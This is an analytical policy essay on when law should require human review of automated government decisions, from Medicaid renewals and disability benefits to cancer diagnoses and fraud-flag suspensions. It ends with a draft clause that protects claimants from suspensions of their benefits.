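Much of the difference between states came from their software. The United States Digital Service, a federal technology team, sent six people to help states that were falling behind. They describe mistakes such as code that multiplied a family's quarterly income by 12 to get its annual income, which tripled the family's apparent income. In four states, the team's work increased automatic renewals by 21.6 percentage points and all renewals by 7.7 points, and cut procedural refusals by 8.3 points, compared with other states. These results come from a study in *Health Affairs*, summarised in Luke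 Farrell's *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*. Farrell worked on the project and co-wrote the study, so he was partly assessing his own work, but two University of Michigan professors, Pamela Herd and Don Moynihan, led the evaluation, according to *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials*, from the university's Ford School.

The reverse happened in 2025, when temporary federal permissions that had made automatic renewal easier expired. California and New Hampshire did not continue most of them. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026) compares the quarters before and after.

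| | Renewed automatically, before | Renewed automatically, after | All renewals, before | All renewals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 78.0% | 35.7% | 90.8% | 69.2% |
| New Hampshire | 74.4% | 26.8% | 86.6% | 64.2% |

In California, renewals by form made up for only about half of the drop in automatic renewals. Some people may no longer have qualified, and some renewals were probably still waiting for a caseworker. But procedural removals also rose as a share of all removals in both states, so missing paperwork seems to explain much of the fall in renewals. Neither state had passed a law requiring a human. A law requiring one for every renewal could avoid the forms, but a caseworker would still have to handle each case.

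In May 2026, 5.7 million people were due for renewal, and states renewed 48 per cent of them automatically, according to CMS's *May 2026* (2026). If a worker had spent 12 minutes approving each automatic renewal, the approvals would have taken about 550,000 hours that month. If May was typical, states would need more than 3,000 extra full-time workers, mostly to confirm what the data had already shown. The 2025 federal budget law will add to the work by requiring some adults to renew every six months instead of every year. Even without this extra work, 13 per cent of the renewals due in May were unfinished at the end of the month.

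Automation can also take coverage away. A fault in the systems of 29 states wrongly ended coverage for more than 400,000 children and families, according to the United States Digital Service's *Cutting red tape for Americans renewing health coverage and government workers*. An official who had to approve each removal might have noticed that a child still qualified, but might also have relied on the same software and accepted its result. Requiring approval for removals would at least add a check where this error did harm, while requiring it for renewals would mostly delay people who were entitled to stay covered.

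Staff may do more good by helping people through the process. In one experiment, people on Medicaid received calls offering help with their renewals. The calls increased successful renewals by only 1.5 per cent overall, but among people who accepted the help, removals for incomplete paperwork fell by 21 percentage points, according to Public Health Post's *Call Me Maybe?*

### Human attention for those who can pay

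If the law doesn't require a human, people with money may get one anyway. Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* defines its title as an unearned ability to avoid AI and receive personal treatment from a human instead. For example, when a child needs mental health care, a family that relies on Medicaid leaves records that software may use to flag it for possible child mistreatment, while a family that pays a private therapist stays out of the system. In legal disputes, wealthy people hire lawyers while others make do with software.

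Lévesque thinks avoiding a machine is only sometimes an advantage. Being able to leave a system gives people power when it investigates or punishes them, but if the system helps people, for example by speeding up border crossings, those shut out of it are the vulnerable ones. She also accepts that AI can be fairer or more accurate than the people it replaces. A wealthy patient who paid a radiologist to overrule better software might therefore be buying a worse diagnosis.

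In practice she would probably buy both, along with an unhurried hour to discuss the result. Inequality in medicine is often about time. The New York Times' *Human interaction is now a luxury good* contrasts leisurely private medicine for the very wealthy with other people's long waits for 15-minute appointments. *Paywalling humans* describes the same tendency in customer service, where speaking to a person is becoming a premium product, and argues that it should stay affordable, especially for vulnerable people.

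A universal right to a human would reduce this inequality only if somebody paid for the staff. Otherwise, the public queue would lengthen and patients with savings would leave it, as Keith Magnuson offered to do when Medicare refused his $600 injection. The right would also be more useful in some places than in others. The radiologist shortfall is 16 per cent in south-east Scotland and 50 per cent in the north. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, callers to Medicaid offices in Hawaii waited an average of 193 minutes in early 2026, when the national median was seven. In North Dakota, 44 per cent of callers gave up. Long waits are hardest on people who are paid by the hour or who pay for calls by the minute.

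### The cost of having nobody

Saving an official's time can harm recipients and cost the programme money. A parent who loses Medicaid over a missing form may skip a prescription or receive a hospital bill. Public Health Post's *Medicaid Renewal and the Risks of Unenrollment* describes a study in which more than half of the people who lost coverage at their annual renewal stayed out of Medicaid for at least a year, though some may have found other insurance. The programme spends up to $500 each time somebody leaves and returns, enough to pay for many phone calls to request a missing form.

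Mistakes also create more work for the state when people do handle the claims. *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right* (2024) examined 780,000 PIP claims from 2019–20. About one claimant in five later had the decision changed, 92,200 of them at reconsideration and 59,400 on appeal. The department may have spent £23 million to £29 million administering the cases it lost on appeal. Having people make the decisions did not prevent these errors, and correcting a decision late is expensive whoever made it.

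An agency that automates may not see these costs in its own accounts, because hospitals treat the uninsured patients, tribunals hear the appeals, and charities help people fill in the forms. New Zealand would have to subtract any such costs from its projected savings. Robodebt was meant to save the Australian government money but cost it billions.

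## Choosing and drafting a rule, case by case

The cost of requiring a human depends on details that a statute can settle in a few words. A law requiring only that "a human must review the decision" leaves open which decisions need review, when the review must happen, what the reviewer must read, and whether the claimant gets any money in the meantime. An agency under pressure to save money will probably choose the cheapest option for each.

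*Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London's councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, says councils used to have a strong reason to involve a person before a decision, because doing so avoided the ban on solely automated decisions. According to the guide, the 2025 Act will probably weaken that reason, except where a decision uses health data or other sensitive information. A legislature that wants an official involved before the decision will therefore have to require it.

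The guide also describes a less familiar way to get a human involved. A person can object to a public body's use of her data for a public task, even if the decision was not solely automated. The body must then stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds to continue, and somebody has to judge whether it does. But the reviewer may consider only the general practice, not the objector's own case.

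*Humans in the Lead*, a guide published by the London Office of Technology and Innovation, asks for more than the law requires. It says there must always be a human able to control the process, explain what happened and respond to residents. This is a sensible aim for a council, but it would be weak as an individual right, because three different people could do those jobs without any of them opening the resident's file.

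### The drafter's choices

The trigger for human review determines who gets it. A rule covering every decision protects people who don't know that anything has gone wrong, but delays everyone else. A rule covering adverse decisions assigns officials to cases where people stand to lose something. Review on request costs least, because most people never ask. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, objects that appeals and opt-outs leave members of the public to discover the harm, understand it and act on it. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), raises a similar concern in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026), which says that people in precarious finances or with certain disabilities may be less able to challenge a decision. A rule can also require review when the software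 reports low confidence in its result. Nobody has to request that review, but it misses cases where the software reports high confidence in a wrong result.

The purpose of involving a human should determine what kind of right the law grants. A human decision suits cases that involve disputed facts or discretion. Sign-off is quicker, and works best when the reviewer has information the software lacks. Review on request suits people who can tell that the result is wrong, and human contact suits people who need to explain or understand something. If the law offers a review, it should require the reviewer to "decide afresh". Shoosmiths says British law is unclear on whether a person can insist on a new decision by a human, or whether the agency could instead correct the data and run the software again.

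The statute should require human involvement after the software produces its result but before the agency applies that result to the person. This timing is consistent with both pieces of official advice. Shoosmiths quotes the ICO's view that human involvement should usually come after the automated decision and relate to the actual outcome. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also in draft, requires it before the organisation applies the decision to the person. The ICO does not count people who only designed the system or typed in the data. It also does not accept occasional spot checks, because the decisions that nobody checked would still be solely automated.

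The law should require a reviewer qualified to answer the question at hand, such as a doctor to judge whether an injection is necessary or a benefits official to judge whether somebody lives in Britain. Demanding more expertise than the question needs makes the queue longer. The law should also specify what happens when nobody qualified is available. The National Audit Office found that staffing problems had contributed to an error in HMRC's travel checks (Civil Service World, *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, 2026). If HMRC had been barred from suspending payments until an experienced official had reviewed each case, the staffing problems would have delayed its enquiries, but families would have kept receiving their payments.

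The reviewer also needs the right information. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary sum look like fraud. A person would recognise the typing error if she saw the original form. She would also know that an address field may be empty because the claimant has a protected address. A reviewer who first sees the label "potential fraudster" may read everything else with suspicion, so a rule could require her to look at the evidence before the label. This takes longer, and the experiment in which clinicians gave their opinion before seeing the AI's answer found no clear gain, so the requirement makes most sense for accusations.

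A minimum time per case is easy to draft, but an official can evade it by leaving a file open while doing something else. The Dutch authority thinks no single length of time is right for every decision. A daily limit on how many cases an official may decide is better, provided the agency adjusts it for difficulty and records the time actually spent.

The power to change the outcome must include a practical way to use it. The Dutch document describes a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to correct the system. An official should be able to reject the software's proposal, replace it, or postpone the decision while she gathers more information. She should also be protected from punishment for honest mistakes, but her employer must still be able to deal with careless work.

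What happens while a decision is pending, or when a deadline is missed, matters at least as much as the number of days allowed. Data protection law allows a month or more to answer a request for human intervention, which is a long time to live without income, but a much shorter deadline might lead to hurried reviews. If payments continue until the official decides, the claimant can afford to wait and the agency has a reason to decide quickly. The same applies to continuing care for a patient halfway through a course of treatment. For a new treatment, the equivalent is automatic approval if the deadline passes without a decision, unless the care is expensive or dangerous.

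### A matrix for sorting tasks

Mackenzie-Gray Scott offers a matrix for deciding where public bodies should use AI. It sorts tasks by how much they vary from case to case and by whether a mistake could interfere with somebody's human rights.

| | A mistake could interfere with human rights | A mistake probably would not, and any harm is usually reversible |
|---|---|---|
| The task varies a lot | AI is unsuitable | AI may be suitable, for example to test or improve a system |
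| The task is routine | AI is efficient, but may still be unsuitable | AI is suitable |

The most difficult quadrant of the matrix covers routine tasks with serious consequences. Software does these tasks well, so the people checking it are more prone to automation bias. Mackenzie-Gray Scott concludes that these tasks always carry some risk to human rights, however rare the errors are. But some risk also remains when people do the tasks. The matrix does not compare the two risks, so it is more useful for finding cases that need a closer look than for deciding them.

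It also depends on what counts as the task. Comparing travel records with a list of claimants is routine. Working out why someone appears not to have come home is less so, because the reasons vary widely and include sepsis and a drive across the Irish border. HMRC's checks went wrong partly because it treated the second task as if it were the first. Similarly, paying a benefit and stopping it may involve the same records and criteria, but wrongly stopping it does far more damage.

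### Signs of an empty review

The ICO expects the human involved to assess every case while she can still affect the outcome. She should have the authority to change that outcome, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data, and the organisation should keep a record. But an impact assessment of the draft guidance (ICO, 2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

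An outsider can often spot the problem with simple arithmetic. Suppose an agency issues 480,000 refusals a year and employs ten reviewers, each of whom works 1,600 hours. Even if they do nothing else, they average two minutes per refusal. A few long reviews can raise the average even when thousands are instant, like Cigna's, so the agency should publish the median time. It should also publish the share of cases in which the reviewer opened the file, because the time she spends hardly matters if she has no access to the file.

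A very low override rate is another warning sign, though it may just mean that the software is good. In Poland, a handbook told staff at public employment offices that their profiling system recorded every change they made, including corrections to data. The Dutch authority reports that the Polish staff rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes, so their low override rate was not evidence that the algorithm was right.

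Targets for agreement are seldom explicit. The Dutch document gives the hypothetical example of an intermediary that handles insurance claims and instructs its assessors not to find for the policyholder too often. A speed target can have the same effect. If an official must finish 60 files a day and fill in a form each time she disagrees with the software, she has a target for agreement, even if her manager has never thought of it that way. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop* lists such performance targets, along with lack of time, skill and information, among the reasons oversight by council officers may fail.

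An empty review can also have legal consequences. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO suggested in 2019 that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its results. A claimant's lawyer could use an agency's time records to make that argument.

### Planting errors to measure a reviewer

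The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch mistakes is to plant some in the cases they review. PPC Land (2025) reports that the Dutch authority suggests planting misleading data or results, as well as counting how often reviewers reject the software's output. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

A benefits agency could start with closed cases on which several experienced officials agree. It would replace the correct outcome with a wrong one, imitating real faults such as a missing return flight. It would put these cases into the reviewers' normal queue and remove them before any letter went out. Reviewers should know that the agency does this, but not which cases it has planted.

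If the agency plants *n* errors and the reviewers catch *k* of them, *k*/*n* estimates their detection rate, the *c* in the cost formula. If they catch 30 out of 50, the estimate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 46 and 72 per cent. If they catch 120 out of 200, the range narrows to between 53 and 67 per cent. An agency can therefore measure a whole office fairly well, but should be slow to judge one official on a handful of planted cases.

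The detection rate also helps to estimate how many real errors get through. If the same office finds 12 real errors in 1,000 ordinary cases, and it catches 60 per cent of errors, there were probably about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 in total, of which eight reached claimants. The detection rate also makes the override rate easier to interpret. If independent checks show that the software gets 2 per cent of cases wrong, an office that catches 60 per cent of errors should correct about 12 cases in every 1,000. If it corrects only one, something has gone wrong with the review.

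The agency also has to include cases in which the software is right, to see how many the reviewers wrongly overturn. Without those cases, a useless official who rejected everything would look perfect, because they would catch every planted error.

Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, because somebody had to think of them first, so the measured detection rate is likely to be too high. A test that everybody fails is still useful. If no official notices the missing journey across the Irish border, more training in automation bias will not help, because nothing in the file would have revealed it. The agency needs better data or a conversation with the claimant.

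### Seven cases

The results below come from asking what is at stake, what the law already requires, what the human is for, whether having one helps, and how much that costs.

| Case | Place in the matrix | Result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous eye screening | Routine, serious | No grader for each clear result; graders take doubtful pictures and a random sample | The sample shows that software misses more disease than graders do |
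| Reading mammograms | Routine, serious | One radiologist reads each | A trial safely leaves low-risk mammograms to software |
| Telling a patient she has cancer | Varied, serious | A clinician tells her, unless she chooses otherwise | Patients told by software understand and cope as well |
| Granting Child Benefit from registers | Routine, usually reversible | No human for awards; an official for families left out | Awards often lead to demands for repayment |
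| Suspending a subsistence benefit after a fraud flag | Varied, serious | An official decides before the money stops | Anyone who disputes a suspension gets money within a day |
| Assessing disability | Varied, serious | An official decides, except for clear awards | Software proves more accurate than officials in a blind comparison |
| Taking an application by chatbot | Varied, reversible with safeguards | An official is available on request | Tests show that the chatbot misleads people more than staff do |

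#### Autonomous eye screening

If software misses the Scottish patient's retinopathy, she could lose some of her sight, though her next routine test may catch it in time. Scotland already lets software clear her. A grader would be there to find disease the software missed, but the IDx-DR trial did not test whether one would, so there is little basis for requiring a grader every time.

The better rule would send unreadable and low-confidence pictures to a grader, along with a random sample of the rest. If graders find no missed disease in a sample of 3,000 cleared tests, the programme can be 95 per cent confident that the software has missed disease in fewer than one in 1,000 cleared tests, assuming that the graders miss nothing. Patients should also have a number to ring if their vision changes. Those who object to AI could ask for a grader in advance, which would cost little if few did.

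The strongest objection is that the sample protects future patients but does not help a woman outside it whose disease the software missed. This is true, and she will probably never ask for a review. But a grader can also miss disease, and she would be no more likely to find out. The result should change if the sample shows that the software misses more disease than graders do in the same programme. If the software does worse only for one group of patients, graders should go back to reading that group's pictures.

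#### Reading mammograms

The rule here requires a radiologist, even though software may clear an eye test alone, because researchers have measured what the radiologist adds. In the Swedish study of 55,581 women, a radiologist and the program together found 15 more cancers than the program would have found alone. MASAI also kept at least one reader for every woman, and European radiation rules call for a practitioner's involvement.

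One radiologist should therefore read each mammogram. The law need not specify whether she sees the software's marks first, because programmes have had good results both ways.

A hospital short of radiologists could reasonably reply that they might do more good reading overdue scans from patients who already have symptoms. Fifteen extra cancers is one for about every 3,700 mammograms, so if each reading takes a minute, a radiologist spends about 62 hours on each extra cancer. The hospital's argument would be decisive if a randomised trial left low-risk mammograms to software alone and found no more interval cancers than when a radiologist read them.

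#### Telling a patient that she has cancer

A clinician who knows the case should tell the patient the diagnosis, in person or by telephone. A person or an AI system has already made the diagnosis by this point, so the clinician's role is to answer questions, notice whether the patient has understood, and arrange what happens next, not to correct it. A volunteer could satisfy a loosely worded right to human contact, but could not tell the patient whether she needs an operation.

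The law requires much less. California's rule on AI-written messages would apparently let a clinic use software to send a patient a cancer diagnosis. Research on language models' bedside manner mostly compares written answers, so it is a poor guide to how people take such news. Half an hour of a nurse's or doctor's time for each diagnosis is a modest demand on staff, because far fewer patients receive a cancer diagnosis than have a scan.

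The main difficulty is the wait. Some patients would rather read the result tonight than wait until Thursday to hear it from a doctor, and many Americans already see test results online before anyone calls them. The clinic should ask the patient which she prefers when it orders the test. If trials found that people who heard from software, with a nurse available immediately, understood their situation and coped as well as those who heard from a doctor, the default could change, but patients should still be able to choose.

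#### Granting Child Benefit from registers

A public register can show that a child has been born and who the parents are, and Austria already pays family allowance without waiting for a claim. Requiring an official to approve each payment would delay thousands of correct payments to catch a few that should not be made. The authority can look for those errors after paying.

British data protection law might not treat such an award as a decision. The ICO's draft guidance excludes systems that only apply a simple rule a human has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The exclusion is harmless when a family receives money, but it would be worrying if an agency relied on it to refuse or stop a benefit, since HMRC's 12-week travel test was also a simple rule that a human had set. The final guidance should limit the exclusion to outcomes that take nothing away.

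Families missing from the register have the most reason to complain, because they get neither an award nor a refusal and so have nothing to appeal. The law should keep the ordinary application open to them and give them an official who can accept other proof. Parents also need an easy way to decline the payment, since a British parent with a high income may not want it if it can lead to a tax charge. If audits found that automatic awards often ended in repayment demands, the authority should ask families to confirm their details before paying, which would still not require an official.

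#### Suspending a subsistence benefit after a fraud flag

A human should decide before a benefit payment is stopped. The claimant may be unable to buy food or pay rent, and the authority can usually choose whether to keep paying while it investigates. The American Constitution already requires a hearing before a state ends welfare payments. British data protection law provides for human review after the decision.

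The Netherlands makes a useful distinction between flagging people and imposing consequences on them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advice from the Dutch data protection authority, covers software that selects people for checks. Tweede Kamer (2025), a written answer to parliament, explains that the authorities may use such software without a specific law if, among other conditions, a flag leads only to questions or information gathering. Any consequences for the person require meaningful human intervention first. Under that rule, HMRC could have used the travel records to decide whom to question, but could not have stopped anyone's payments without meaningful human intervention.

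As Michigan's fraud findings suggest, human review probably helps here, but the official needs information beyond the flag.

The strongest objection is that dishonest claimants will collect more money. Suppose a system flags 100 people who each receive £100 a week, and 40 are not entitled to it. If an official spends an hour on each case, at £30 an hour, the reviews cost £3,000. With four weeks' notice, the 40 receive another £16,000, some of which the state may recover. The other 60 keep £24,000 that they would otherwise have gone without for a month, even if the state repaid it later. That seems a fair price. If 95 of the 100 were not entitled, the state would pay them £38,000 to avoid withholding £2,000 from the other five, and shorter notice would be reasonable.

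An agency could reduce the need for an official by limiting the harm a suspension causes. If anyone who disputed a suspension received an emergency payment within a day, without having to prove anything, review on request might be enough.

#### Assessing disability

The case for requiring a human decision is hard to make here because officials are not very good at making these decisions. Claimants wait months for a PIP decision, and tribunals overturn many of those that are appealed. A defender of software could reasonably ask how claimants benefit from having a human decide.

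The claimant gets a chance to explain what her records leave out. People with the same diagnosis may differ in whether they can cook a meal, and the same person may manage it one day but not the next. The tribunals that correct the department's mistakes are also made up of people, who often hear from the claimant directly. The official who decides should therefore have spoken to her, or have a full account from someone who has, and a clinician should have reviewed the medical evidence. American law already requires something close to this medical review.

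Software could still gather and summarise records, and it could make awards when the evidence plainly meets the criteria, as is often the case for people near the end of life. In Britain, the stricter conditions for health data would apply to those automatic awards.

To change this result, researchers would need to give the same claims to software, to ordinary officials and to an experienced panel that did not know what the others had decided. If the software agreed with the panel more often than the officials did, including on rare and fluctuating conditions, it could decide most awards, and officials could spend their time on the claims it proposed to refuse.

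#### Taking an application by chatbot

A chatbot needs no human beside it to take an application at midnight in the claimant's own language. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warns in the lecture *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* that chatbots can also mislead people, misinterpret their questions or fail to pass on complex cases.

The worst of these mistakes leaves almost no trace. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she does not qualify, she may close the window and never apply. Because the agency never formally refused her, a rule that covers only adverse decisions would not help her. The law should let her reach an official at any point in the conversation and treat the date of her first message as the date of her application. It should also require the chatbot to offer to pass people to an official whenever it tells them they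 are not entitled.

An agency will object that everyone will ask for the official and the telephone queue will return. Some people will ask, particularly at first. The agency can improve the chatbot or offer to call people back. To find out whether people are right to avoid the chatbot, the agency could send trained testers with known circumstances to both the chatbot and the staff. If the chatbot misled more testers, it should handle only the simplest claims. If the staff misled more, the agency should tell people who insist on a human that the chatbot gives better advice.

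### A clause for suspensions

The suspension case needs the most careful drafting because an authority gains from a loose rule and the claimant has the least time to challenge it. A clause might read:

> (1) An official must decide that a claimant is probably not entitled to the amount being paid before an authority stops, suspends or reduces a benefit for food, housing or the upkeep of a child because it suspects fraud or error or because the claimant has not answered an enquiry.
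>
> (2) Before deciding, the official must read the claimant's file, search the authority's other records for evidence of entitlement, and speak to the claimant or personally try to do so on three separate days.
>
> (3) An automated suspicion, the records that produced it and a failure to reply are not enough evidence, even together.
>
> (4) The official must send the claimant written reasons that identify the evidence. Payment continues for 28 days afterwards, unless the official has evidence of a false or stolen identity.
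>
> (5) If the claimant asks for a review within 28 days, or later with good reason, payment continues or restarts until a different official decides the case afresh.
>
> (6) If an authority breaches this section, it must restore the payment, with arrears, within two working days.

An official with 60 files to finish in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. Under an ordinary sign-off rule, she can finish fastest by approving every suspension, but under this clause the fastest lawful option is to leave the payments in place, because she has to find evidence before she can stop one. If she rushes, the authority loses money, rather than the claimant losing her rent money. If the authority wants more suspensions, it has to give its officials more time.

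The official could still cheat by pasting a stock sentence into every letter, but subsection (3) makes this harder. If it mentioned only the suspicion and the failure to reply, she could write that travel records showed the claimant abroad, which merely repeats the reason for the flag. Subsection (3) prevents this by including the records too, but that creates extra work. When a payroll record shows that a claimant has a well-paid job, the official will still have to ring the employer, even though the record is probably right. Because the rule can't ensure that officials read each case, an auditor would also need to compare the letters with the time records and plant some false suspicions.

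A claimant who never asks, such as the mother with sepsis, is a harder test. She doesn't open the letter or answer the telephone. Subsection (1) still requires an official to decide, and subsection (2) requires the official to check the payroll records. If she has a job, those records may show that she is still employed in Britain, in which case the enquiry ends without her knowing. If she has no job, the official has only the flight record and her silence, which are not enough, so the payment continues.

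The clause would also protect, for a while, a man who really has emigrated and ignores every letter. The authority would have to keep paying until it found other evidence, such as the child's enrolment at a school abroad or a new family living at the address. Some authorities will find this exasperating, but it is reasonable to expect them to visit the house if they suspect a family has left the country, and a visit might settle the question in an afternoon.

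The mother could still lose her payment if an official followed every step but reached the wrong conclusion. She might come home from hospital in the sixth week and find that her payment had stopped two weeks earlier. She would have missed the 28-day deadline, but a hospital stay is a good reason for being late, so under subsection (5) her payment restarts when she asks for a review.
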